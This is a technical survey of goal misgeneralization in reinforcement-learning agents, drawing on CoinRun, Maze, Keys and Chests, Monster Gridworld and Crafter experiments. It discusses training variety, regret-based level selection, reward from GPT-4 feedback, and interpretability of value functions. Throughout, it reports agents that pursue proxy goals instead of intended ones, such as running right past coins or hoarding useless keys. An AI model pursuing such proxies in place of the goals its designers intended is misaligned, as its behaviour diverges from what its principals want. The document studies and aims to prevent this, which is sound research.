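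In a training set of 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels with the coin out of place. In a set of 500, it would be only ten, and an agent might memorize where the coin is on each. The share that an agent needs may therefore depend on the size of the training set, but Langosco and colleagues don't report testing a set that small. They also didn't try shares between zero and 2%.

### What ignoring the coin costs

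The reward at stake in this experiment is small. As an illustration, suppose an agent ignores the coin but hits it by chance on 55% of moved-coin levels, about the rate that Armstrong and colleagues measured for their script. Compared with an agent that always gets the coin, it loses the other 45%. If a share α = 0.02 of the training levels has a moved coin, the cost of ignoring it is

0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009,

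or 0.9 percentage points of success. At α = 0.001, the cost is only 0.045 points. The real figures will differ, because some of the script's misses are deaths and no trained agent collects every coin.

In the CoinRun sweep by Cobbe and colleagues, the IMPALA network's training scores with 8,000, 12,000, 16,000 and unlimited levels all lay between 98.04% and 98.14%. Each score is an average over five runs, and averages this close suggest that single runs differed by a few tenths of a point at most. Someone who knew what a coin-seeking agent should score would therefore notice a loss of 0.9 points, but anyone else could mistake it for slightly clumsier play. Procgen's version of the game is harder, so its scores probably vary more from run to run.

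Such a small loss can still redirect training because PPO adjusts the policy based on individual steps rather than comparing the average scores of finished policies, and the errors on a moved-coin level can be large. Suppose the value function predicts 6 points and the agent unexpectedly runs into the coin, which is worth 10. The one-step error is 10 − 6 = +4, so training makes the moves that led to the coin more likely. A run of 200 million steps contains roughly 2 million episodes, about 40,000 of them with a moved coin. On ordinary levels, steering towards the coin and steering towards the end earn the same reward, so those levels do little to cancel the updates.

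Missed coins may also account for a larger share of the training than 0.9%. An ordinary episode lasts about 100 steps, but an agent that reaches the wall without the coin can stay there until the game's 1,000-step limit. If this happened in 0.9% of episodes, they would supply about 8% of all training steps, and the agent's random moves would sometimes take it back to the coin.

Ordinary levels still reward moves to the right, however, and the network may carry that habit over to levels where the coin lies behind the character. If levels with moved coins are very rare, they might not overcome the habit. According to the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training that stops within 0.9 points of the best possible score could still produce a policy that ignores the coin. When 2% of training levels had moved coins, CoinRun agents still mostly learned to seek the coin.

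### How far the reward has to move

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the right-hand end of the level during training, then tested the agents on other ranges. Agents trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% collected coins anywhere in the level.

In that experiment, the coin was at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length with equal probability, so about two thirds of the coins were away from the end. Under the assumptions of the illustration above, ignoring the coin would lower the success rate by about 30 percentage points. Coins were often moved away from the end, but only a short way, whereas in Langosco and colleagues' experiment they were rarely moved but could be anywhere. CoinRun agents learned to seek the coin in both experiments. Neither group reports an experiment in which coins were moved rarely and only a short way.

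Maze needed more variety than CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top-right corner, increased the region's size from 1 to 16, and tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Scores rose as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. With a 5 × 5 region, the cheese is away from the exact corner in most mazes, a far higher share than CoinRun's 2%, but an agent trained that way still sometimes went to the corner.

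Whether a level is distinguishing depends on the proxy goal. When the cheese is two cells from the corner, an agent that goes to the corner and stops will miss it, but an agent that goes to the top-right region and then looks for the cheese will find it. The second strategy works on every training maze, however many there are, and fails only when the cheese is outside that region. In CoinRun, the 2% of coins that were moved were not confined to a small region, which explains part of the difference between the games but not all of it, because Shah and colleagues' coins were also confined to one.

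The way each game displays its levels may explain some of the rest. CoinRun's picture is centred on the character, so a coin at 85% of the level's length can look much like a coin at 40%. Maze shows the whole maze in a fixed frame, so cheese at the bottom left appears where the agent has never seen it. Because the standard IMPALA network has separate weights for each position, what it learns about cheese in one corner may not carry over to another. Training a network with average pooling on the same mazes would test this.

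A detour in a maze also reduces the discounted reward only slightly. If an agent heads for the corner first and this adds 10 steps to its route to nearby cheese, discounting reduces the 10-point reward by only 10 × (1 − 0.999¹⁰), or about 0.1 points. Training therefore only weakly favors going straight to the cheese. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin, however, may never return to it and so lose the whole reward.

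Finally, location may be easier to learn than the cheese's appearance. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) suggest in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* that a rule based on position may be simpler, or that the cheese may not be conspicuous enough in the image. They don't test either possibility, but a gridworld experiment on how prominently the agent sees each object gives the second some indirect support.

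### Training on levels with high regret

That experiment comes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who wanted rare distinguishing levels to have more influence on training. Their approach uses regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible play on a level:

regret(π, ℓ) = highest return any policy can earn on ℓ − return that π earns on ℓ.

Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese 10 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.999, the best possible return is 0.999⁹, or about 0.99. A mouse that goes to an empty corner and stays there earns 0, so its regret is 0.99. The same behavior has no regret if the cheese is in the corner, or if walls enclose the cheese, because then no policy could do better.

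Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. In minimax-regret training, a second program, the adversary, searches for levels on which the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary gives it more levels with the cheese away from the corner. Once the agent reliably finds the cheese, its regret on these levels is low, and the adversary no longer prioritizes them.

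Training to minimize worst-case regret prevents goal misgeneralization under ideal conditions. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy plays every level optimally and so has zero regret on all of them. If training brings the agent's worst-case regret down to at most ε, its average regret is also at most ε on any mixture of levels, even one made up entirely of distinguishing levels. Ordinary training has no such guarantee, because a large loss on rare levels hardly affects the average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best possible score on every mixture has worst-case regret of at most ε.

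The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see the whole level, as in CoinRun, where the coin is often off the screen. Even the best policy then has some unavoidable regret. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that this can stall learning. Once the agent's worst-case regret is as low as possible, the adversary picks only levels where the agent can't reduce its regret further, even if it could still improve on others.

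Choosing levels by regret works better than choosing those with low returns. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary look for low returns in their corner maze, in most settings about 80% of the levels it kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents performed poorly even on ordinary levels.

### The three gridworlds

The experiments use three simple games on a 13 × 13 grid, where each cell has a 25% chance of being a wall. Each game has one generator for ordinary levels and another that produces mostly distinguishing levels.

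| Game | Intended objective | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

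Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with PPO and a network based on IMPALA, for 200 million steps in the two cheese games and 400 million in Keys and Chests. They varied the share α of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. The results below come from tests on distinguishing levels. In tests on ordinary levels, the agents played well, except for Keys and Chests agents trained only on distinguishing levels.

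The experiments compared ordinary training, which drew new levels from the mixture throughout, with two kinds of adversary. Prioritized level replay alternates between estimating the agent's regret on newly drawn levels and training the agent on stored ones. Its store holds 4,096 levels, and it keeps those with the highest regret. ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce more distinguishing levels from one already in the store.

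To calculate regret, the adversary needs the best possible return on a level. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has earned there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried calculating the best return exactly by solving each level with a shortest-path algorithm, which is feasible in small gridworlds but not in most games.

### Results and failures

Ordinary training succeeded only when distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of the total in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some with less. ACCEL with exact regret performed well in all three games at every share above zero, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Prioritized level replay with the practical estimate was the least reliable of the regret-based methods.

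More ordinary training helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. With smaller shares, further training brought diminishing returns, and even the longest runs performed worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million steps.

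The result for the dish also depended on how prominent it was in the agent's input, a stack of grids that each mark the position of one kind of object. In the main experiments, six identical grids marked the dish and one marked the cheese, to make the dish more prominent. When one grid marked each, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Adding grids for the dish made agents significantly more likely to pursue it. An agent may therefore need more variety when a proxy is easier to see than the intended objective. However, the experiment compares two objects, so it only indirectly supports the idea that Maze agents favor location because the cheese is inconspicuous.

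In another experiment, closer to the Maze sweep, Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the cheese on distinguishing levels to a square region around the corner, then tested agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Ordinary training did poorly at every region size they tried. The regret-based methods trained on the distinguishing levels more often and in some cases produced agents that found the cheese throughout the maze.

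In the main experiments, the regret-based methods also failed when α was 0. Their adversaries had no distinguishing levels to select or copy, and the agents pursued the proxy goal. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese, or change the numbers of keys and chests, succeeded even when α was 0.

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical regret estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels, so an agent is unlikely to earn a high return there by chance. If it has never opened the chests quickly, its highest recorded return is too low, and the level appears to have little regret. Suppose the best possible return is 2.8, the agent usually earns 2.0, and its record is 2.1. The true regret is 0.8, but the estimate is 0.1. ACCEL made matters worse by copying levels that were wrongly favored under this estimate.

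Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Better adversaries and higher shares of distinguishing levels made agents succeed in more positions, but some agents that did well overall still missed the cheese in a few; average scores can hide these failures. In the two cheese games, the regret-based methods took about 80 minutes to run instead of 40, because the adversary needs extra play to estimate regret.

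### Feedback from a language model in Maze

Nait El Barj and Sautory used GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model from OpenAI, to try to correct Maze agents without training them on mazes where the cheese lay outside its usual region. That region was at the top-right corner, as in Langosco and colleagues' sweep, with sizes up to 10. A baseline agent trained on the game's reward for 75 million steps. A second agent trained the same way for two thirds of that time, then switched to a reward based on GPT-4 Turbo's judgments of the agents' play.

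To produce this reward, the researchers gave GPT-4 text descriptions of 300 routes the agent had taken and asked how its training might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable in training. The researchers then recorded the agent in 158 mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and formed 1,800 pairs of recordings. For each pair, GPT-4 picked the better route. It tended to favor the second route, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They then trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict these preferences and used its output as the agent's reward.

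The agent finished its training on the original mazes. When the cheese could be anywhere, it scored higher than the baseline for region sizes 2 to 7 and 9, and about the same for the other three. The gain was largest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, where the cheese is always in the corner, because even a perfect reward model can't distinguish the two goals on those mazes.

The gain shrank in larger regions because the baseline agent was learning to find the cheese on its own. Nait El Barj and Sautory also tried an equal mixture of the game's reward and the reward model's output. For regions smaller than 4, the mixture did no better than the game's reward alone, probably because the model's occasional penalties for going to the corner were too weak. They describe training one agent of each kind per region size, so small differences between neighbouring sizes, such as success at 9 but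 not at 8, may be due to chance.

GPT-4 was better at judging routes than finding them. Given 100 example routes, half of which reached the cheese, it correctly judged whether they did in 77% of cases. It solved only 10% of mazes itself, and every maze it solved needed three moves or fewer. The agent never trained on the changed mazes, but the reward model did, so the method still required someone to generate mazes with the cheese in new places.

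### Finding the features that need to vary

All of these methods depend on a source of levels in which the proxy goal and the intended objective require different behavior. An adversary that could choose only among ordinary CoinRun seeds might search all 4.3 billion of them without finding one that penalizes a perfect right-runner. When the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its designers let it change the relevant features. The reward must also be correct on the unusual levels, or training on them will teach the wrong goal.

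A designer therefore has to know which features should vary independently, or have a way to find them. GPT-4's answers in the Maze study show that a language model might help, but that someone needs to sort its suggestions. One published answer lists eight possible problems, including the cheese's location, the size of the maze, the mouse's starting point and decoy objects. Nait El Barj and Sautory acted only on the cheese's location, which earlier experiments had already shown to be important.

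Another option is to inspect the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of simple conditions that a person can read. In its training gridworld, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The tree showed that the agent hadn't learned to look for the goal, and tests with the goal and lava in new places confirmed this. The agent got stuck, which is closer to a capability failure than to goal misgeneralization. Reading the policy showed what to vary, but a convolutional network with 600,000 weights is much harder to read than a small tree.

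Brown and Young instead try to predict from an agent's training how it will behave in unfamiliar environments. With reliable predictions, a designer could identify the likely proxy goal before anyone builds a test for it.

Moving the coin separates it from the right-hand end of the level, but its colour and shape remain paired with the reward, so the goal is still ambiguous. Shah and colleagues propose estimating what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training would cause goal misgeneralization if they changed. Varying a few well-chosen features may be enough if that fraction is small, but if it is large, designers will need to vary far more than the position of the reward.

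## What the agent's value estimates and subgoals depend on

Moving the coin shows where an agent goes, but not what in the image it has learned to treat as valuable, which could be the coin, the wall behind it, or anything else that appears near the end of a level. The value function assigns a number to every image, so researchers can trace that number back to parts of the image, or change the image and check whether the number changes. They have done both in CoinRun, and the two methods gave different results for the coin.

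### Tracing a value estimate back to objects

In 2020, researchers examined what networks trained on the original CoinRun respond to. Their main network had five convolutional layers, no residual connections and no memory. After about 2 billion steps of PPO, it failed about one level in 200. The coin is the game's only reward, so the network's value estimate amounts to the probability of finishing the level, discounted for delay.

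The researchers used attribution, which divides a network's output among the parts that produced it. Let A(x) be the numbers in one hidden layer when the network receives image x, and let F be the rest of the network, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). The method raises all the numbers in the layer together from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each one contributes to the change in V:

attribution = A(x) × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα.

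Here ∇F is the sensitivity of the output to each number, and the multiplication is element by element. The attributions add up to V(x) − F(0), so they account for the whole estimate except a fixed baseline. The researchers then reduced the layer's 32 channels to a few combinations, which they called features, and labelled each by looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly.

"Understanding RL Vision" identifies features in the network's third convolutional layer for coins, saws, enemies moving left and several kinds of edge. Coins mostly raised the value estimate, while saws and enemies mostly lowered it. Some of the network's errors are consistent with these labels. In one case the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network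 mistook the crouching character for a saw.

To test the labels, the researchers edited the weights so that the next layer no longer received the saw feature. Saws then caused failure on 12.76% of 10,000 levels instead of 0.37%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. Making saws invisible to the unedited network raised the figure to 32.20%, so the network must have other ways of detecting saws. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised the failures they caused from 0.16% to 4.69%. The researchers don't report an edit for coins.

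### Value estimates after 100 and 100,000 levels

By contrast, the value estimate of a network trained on only 100 levels rose smoothly over the course of a level, which suggests that the network had memorized how many steps were left. The features behind the estimate detected irrelevant background objects.

On memorized levels, the network can predict reward well just by recognizing the level and the agent's position in it. If the agent almost always gets the coin, the value of an image is close to 0.999ⁿ, where n is the number of steps remaining. That is 0.905 with 100 steps to go and 0.951 with 50. A distinctive piece of background can identify the position as well as a saw can. On a new level, the same background doesn't indicate how far away the coin is.

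The researchers then trained two networks on each of seven sets of levels. Two researchers separately rated eight features of each network on how consistently each picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table gives the average, lowest and highest of the four ratings at each set size.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed, run 1 | Unseen levels completed, run 2 | Features rated interpretable, average | Lowest and highest rating |
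|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.81% | 64.13% | 20% | 4%, 53% |
| 300 | 66.95% | 67.64% | 13% | 6%, 23% |
| 1,000 | 74.93% | 73.46% | 14% | 10%, 21% |
| 3,000 | 89.87% | 90.36% | 35% | 24%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.53% | 97.44% | 68% | 54%, 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.66% | 98.89% | 85% | 75%, 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.25% | 99.35% | 84% | 70%, 96% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so the training score doesn't show the change inside them. Ratings and test scores both rise with the number of training levels, but at different rates. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, the test score rises by 11 points while the average rating doesn't rise. Between 10,000 and 30,000, the test score rises by only 1.3 points and the average rating by about 17.

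The ratings are much less reliable than the scores. One researcher rated one of the networks trained on 100 levels at 52.5%, and the other rated it at 8.75%. Neither knew the number of training levels, but they could partly guess it, since a smooth value curve suggests a small training set. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which can exaggerate it. They call the results primarily illustrative.

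### The diversity hypothesis

To explain the pattern, the researchers proposed a diversity hypothesis, which holds that networks tend to develop features people can interpret if and only if the training levels vary enough in what those features describe. Without that variation, training doesn't favor general features over memorized ones. The "if" part is looser, because networks won't develop features for variation that is irrelevant to the task.

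CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the researchers found clear features for objects but few at other levels of description. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the early layers seemed mostly to store particular combinations of colours. Its rules are also few and fixed, and the researchers could hardly decipher the mixed features in later layers.

Another experiment fits the hypothesis less well. The researchers tried to generate images that would strongly activate particular features, a method that works for networks trained on photographs, but for CoinRun it produced clouds of colour. They retrained the network on generated artwork to add visual variety, but saw no noticeable difference. They suspect that simple visual shortcuts still solve the game, so variety may have to be judged against what a task demands. They consider the hypothesis highly unproven.

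On this hypothesis, training encourages a network to learn what a coin looks like, because coins appear in front of many backgrounds and after many different obstacles. Training does not encourage the network to value the coin separately from the end of the level.

### Taking the coin out of the picture

Langosco and colleagues measured the agent's value estimate on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

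The correct value estimate depends on the policy. If an agent usually runs past a coin halfway through a level, its estimate there shouldn't be close to 10 points, even if its critic recognizes the coin perfectly. The end of a level is a clearer case when the coin isn't there. No reward is within reach, and an agent that stays at the wall will earn nothing, so the correct value is close to 0. A high estimate there is an error regardless of how one interprets the agent's goal.

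To find out what raised the agent's value estimate at the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues mapped how sensitive the estimate was to each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Coins, enemies and saws stood out occasionally, but it was often unclear whether they raised or lowered the estimate. From these maps alone, they could conclude only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, which might still matter somewhat.

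### Why the two studies may disagree about the coin

Coins contributed to the value estimate in the 2020 study, but removing them made no visible difference in the later one. Both results could be correct, because ordinary training doesn't determine how much a network's value estimate depends on the coin and how much on the wall.

The 2020 paper gives an example. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. A network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. All three networks give the same estimate on every ordinary level, but removing the coin lowers it by 1, 3 or 0 points respectively. Two groups that train different networks may therefore reach different conclusions about how much the estimate depends on the coin.

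The networks differed in several ways that could affect this division:

- The 2020 network played the original game, with the velocity squares that Procgen's version leaves out. Its coin feature also responded strongly to the square that indicates running right at full speed, so it wasn't purely a coin detector.
- Langosco and colleagues used the residual IMPALA network, with three times as many convolutional layers.
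- The main 2020 network trained for about ten times as long, which gave its critic more opportunity to pick up small improvements in prediction.

The effect may also be too small to detect in the later test's average over varied images. The shape that the 2020 network mistook for a coin raised the network's estimate by only 3 points, since the estimate was already at 95%. The shape was also next to a wall, so this case doesn't show how the network would have valued a coin in the open.

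Removing the coin is a better test of whether the value estimate depends on it than attribution on ordinary levels, which does not separate the coin's effect from the wall's. The weights of the 2020 networks are public, so researchers could run this test on those networks, or remove the coin feature as the original group removed the saw feature. If the value estimate fell but the agent still ran to the end, the critic would depend on the coin and the policy would not.

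### An end wall that the agent can walk through

The policy and the value function can depend on different things. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The value estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin is during training, so an agent seeking the highest value would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases, the agent went through the wall and kept moving right.

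The agent never stopped or turned back in 114 trials, so the true rate of doing so is very probably below 3%. This rules out the wall as the policy's destination and suggests that the policy simply moves right. Langosco and colleagues call this a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because the critic uses the wall as a proxy for the coin and the policy uses moving right as a proxy for reaching the wall.

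The critic affects the policy only during training, so this doesn't mean that the agent overrides its own value estimates. Every successful training episode ended at the coin, so neither the policy nor the critic had ever received an image from beyond the wall. They generalized differently to those images, even though they use the same image encoder.

If training continued with the permeable wall, the critic's estimates would at first make the agent less likely to leave the wall. Suppose the estimate falls from 9 to 7 as the character passes through. The one-step error is 0.999 × 7 − 9, or about −2, which makes that move less likely. The policy would then learn to wait at an empty wall until the critic's estimate there fell for lack of reward. Langosco and colleagues add that, conversely, a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the correct values.

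### What each part retains about individual levels

A policy and a critic need different information, which may help explain why they generalize differently. If two CoinRun levels each have a saw just ahead of the character, the right action is the same on both. But if the coin is 30 steps away on one and 300 on the other, the discounted reward is 9.7 points on the first and 7.4 on the second, so recognizing the level improves the critic's estimate without improving the policy's choice of action.

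Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this difference in Procgen. They compared standard PPO agents, whose policy and critic share an image encoder, with agents that have a separate encoder for each. They calculated the mutual information between each encoder's output and other quantities. The table gives the change in mutual information for each separate encoder relative to the shared one.

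| What the encoder's output reveals | Policy's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the image comes from | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward is still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one image to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two images are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The agents trained on Procgen's usual easy setting. Garcin and colleagues also calculated what share of the information about individual levels in the images each encoder kept. The shared encoder kept 65.2%, more than the policy's own encoder (52.3%) but less than the critic's (88.4%).

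Information about the training levels can harm the policy. Garcin and colleagues adapt a bound by Bertran and colleagues so that the limit on the generalization gap depends on the information about training levels in the policy's encoder, but not in the critic's. Agents with separate encoders for the policy and critic scored higher on both training and unseen levels than agents with a shared encoder. Having about twice as many parameters doesn't explain their advantage, because they also beat shared networks four times their size.

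The training schedule also differed between the shared and separate networks. In the settings Garcin and colleagues list, the shared network made three passes over each batch of play, while with separate encoders the policy made one pass and the critic nine. More passes over the same data give a network more opportunity to memorize it, so some of the difference in level information may come from the schedule.

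Keeping less information about levels doesn't always improve performance. Garcin and colleagues also tested Phasic Policy Gradient, a variant of PPO that periodically trains the policy's encoder to predict value from large, varied batches of play. With separate encoders, the policy's encoder kept 75.5% of the level information, more than in PPO, yet the agents performed better. They conclude that the policy benefits from information about value if it holds across levels.

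The critic can influence a policy even when they share no weights. When the policy had a separate encoder, that encoder's output contained 37% more information about future reward than the shared encoder's, although it wasn't trained to predict reward. The increase came from the images the agent saw, which contained more of this information, since both encoders kept about 90% of what was available. The critic's advantage estimates had led the agent to situations in which value was easier to infer from the image.

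These measurements concern information and don't identify a goal, but they suggest a reason for what happened at the permeable wall. The critic has to estimate how much of the level is left, and the end wall is a very good sign that little remains. The policy, by contrast, only has to keep moving right once it has cleared the last obstacle.

### A critic that values objects when they are useful

In some critics, an object's value does depend on the conditions under which it helps. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) trained a PPO agent on Crafter, a simplified 2D version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a sword, and gains or loses 0.1 points as its health changes. It needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond.

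Naderi and colleagues edited recorded game states and compared the critic's value estimates. For the diamond, they made four versions of each state, with both the diamond and the pickaxe, only the diamond, only the pickaxe, or neither. They excluded states in which the agent had the materials to make the pickaxe immediately. The version with both objects had the highest value in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% for a random ranking. A similar test with iron and the stone pickaxe gave the expected result in 87.67% of cases, and a ripe plant had a higher value than an unripe one in 99.31%.

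The estimated value of water and food also depended on the agent's need. In 82.25% of cases, adding water to the surroundings raised the value estimate most when the agent was low on both health and water. The figure for food was 83.24%.

The Crafter critic had an advantage over the one in CoinRun because its training included diamonds that the agent couldn't yet use. A Crafter agent can come across a diamond before it has a pickaxe, whereas a CoinRun agent in ordinary training sees coins only at the end of the level.

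Where Crafter's training offers no such contrast, the same critic uses the agent's inventory as a stand-in for the rewards already earned. Each achievement is rewarded only once, and the agent has no memory of which ones it has completed, but a player with many tools has usually completed many. When Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late game states, the late inventory lowered the value estimate in both states in 89.1% of pairs. An agent given a full set of tools at the start would still have rewards to earn, but its critic would probably predict that most of them were gone.

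Unlike the behavior at the permeable wall, the Crafter agent's behavior fits its value estimates. The agent walked into lava in 69% of test episodes, and in 71.84% of those cases its estimate of future reward was negative just beforehand. The reward was at fault because it deducted points for slowly losing health but not for walking into lava, which ends the game. The agent stopped walking into lava when Naderi and colleagues added a 2-point penalty for death.

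### Keys that no longer open anything

An object may also be worth collecting only because it makes a later reward possible. Langosco and colleagues studied this with Keys and Chests, a game they adapted from Procgen's Heist after a 2019 suggestion by Matthew Barnett. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses one to open each chest. It earns a reward for each chest it opens but none for picking up keys.

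The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. Every key could open a chest, so the number of keys limited the reward, and looking for more keys was always worthwhile. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

This habit could arise from the training updates. Suppose the critic estimates 3.0 points of future reward before the agent picks up a key and 3.8 afterwards, because the agent can now open another chest. The one-step error is then about +0.8, and training makes picking up keys more likely even though the game gives no reward for it. When a maze has more keys than chests, the extra keys add no reward, but a policy trained with such updates may still go after them. Langosco and colleagues don't report the critic's estimates in this game, so this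 account is untested.

If detours for extra keys delay the last chest by 30 steps, discounting reduces that chest's reward by only about 3%. Some agents lost much more because they occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen while chests remained unopened. This looks more like a mistake about what is in the maze than a preference for too many keys. The behavior may be rare in training because plentiful chests keep the inventory small.

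The average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training. Part of that drop could come from the mazes themselves, because the scarcer object limits how much any player can earn. The detours are therefore better evidence than the drop in reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this problem in their version by comparing agents tested on the same kind of maze.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

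Longer training episodes prevented a similar habit in a game that Shah and colleagues call Monster Gridworld. The game starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters on a 14 × 14 grid. Five shields are enough to destroy all the monsters, but the agent can carry ten. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the shields had stopped being useful, while agents trained on 100-step or 200-step episodes did not.

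Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, dropped the best and worst, and tested the remaining eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on the longer episodes picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random, so they were no longer looking for shields.

The 25-step agents collected somewhat fewer shields and more apples than they would have if they had always preferred shields. They had received the relevant feedback in training, since apples earned points and shields never did, and they could see the whole grid, including whether any monsters were left.

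The agents trained on 25-step episodes lacked practice without monsters, and more training of the same kind was unlikely to provide it. Every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its performance had levelled off. For the 25-step agents, that is at least 120 million episodes, nearly all of which ended while monsters were still around. In a longer episode, a successful agent removes the monsters and then gets practice without them.

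The missing variation can be as simple as the number of steps a task requires. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic problems in which the computer asks for two unknown values and then gives the answer. When a new problem had one or three unknowns, the model asked the right number of questions. When it had none, the model still asked needless questions, such as "What's 6?", before it answered. None of the examples had shown a problem that could be solved without asking.

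In another of their games, the agent's growing skill makes a useful habit harmful while training is still under way. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and new trees grow faster when more are standing. With n trees left out of a maximum of ten, the chance of a new one at each step is

0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11),

but never less than one in a million. That gives about 29% with nine trees standing and 9% with one. With none, a new tree takes a million steps on average.

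At first the agent could barely chop, so chopping faster always brought more reward. It then became good enough to clear almost every tree and earned very little reward for a long time. As training continued, it eventually learned to chop only when more than six trees were standing. When Shah and colleagues let the growth rate fall to zero, the agent cut down the last tree and had no further reward to learn from.

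## What decides between goals that earn the same reward

When two goals earn the same reward on every training level, the reward doesn't determine which one an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier. A proxy goal may be easier because it depends on simpler features, or on features that the network's design favors. It may also be denser, meaning that the agent makes progress towards it more often than it earns the reward. Later experiments suggest that chance and the order of training also affect which goal an agent learns.

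### Easy features and frequent progress

In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' Cheese on a Dish game, agents given ordinary training were more likely to pursue the dish when more grids of their input marked it, which made it easier to detect. The number of grids had little effect on how often the regret-based methods selected levels that distinguish the two goals, or on how well their agents did.

The effect of density is harder to isolate. Langosco and colleagues draw an analogy to evolution, which selects for having descendants but has produced people who care more about food and love. They also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy reward.

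A CoinRun agent never receives a reward for moving right, so density can affect that behavior only indirectly. One possible route is through the critic, whose value estimate tends to rise as the character advances. Each rise makes the preceding move more probable, and on a long level this happens many times before the coin comes into view. By then the agent habitually moves right, which already collects the coin, so responding to the coin adds almost nothing to the reward. Researchers could test this explanation by showing the coin's position on the screen from the start of each level.

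### The yellow gem and the red line

In the earlier CoinRun and Maze experiments, the proxy was a place or a direction. Langosco and colleagues also ran a test in which position favoured neither goal. They trained an agent in Maze to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random spot, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. It had apparently learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

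Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) re-examined this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and found that shrinking the images sometimes erased the objects the agent was choosing between. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 × 64 for the agent, which leaves only two or three pixels per cell in the largest mazes. In a sample of 100 levels, lines disappeared completely about half the time and gems about 20% of the time, so the agent often chose the gem when it couldn't see the red line at all.

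Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a 5 × 5 maze with no dead ends and redrew the objects in pure colours to compare them fairly. A training run took 40 GPU-minutes instead of 40 GPU-hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. Most groups had 100 agents that differed only in random seed, which set both the starting weights and the training levels. Each agent then played 1,000 unseen levels for each pair of objects.

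A competent agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random play. On its way to one object, an agent stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore count a choice rate of 80% as a full preference.

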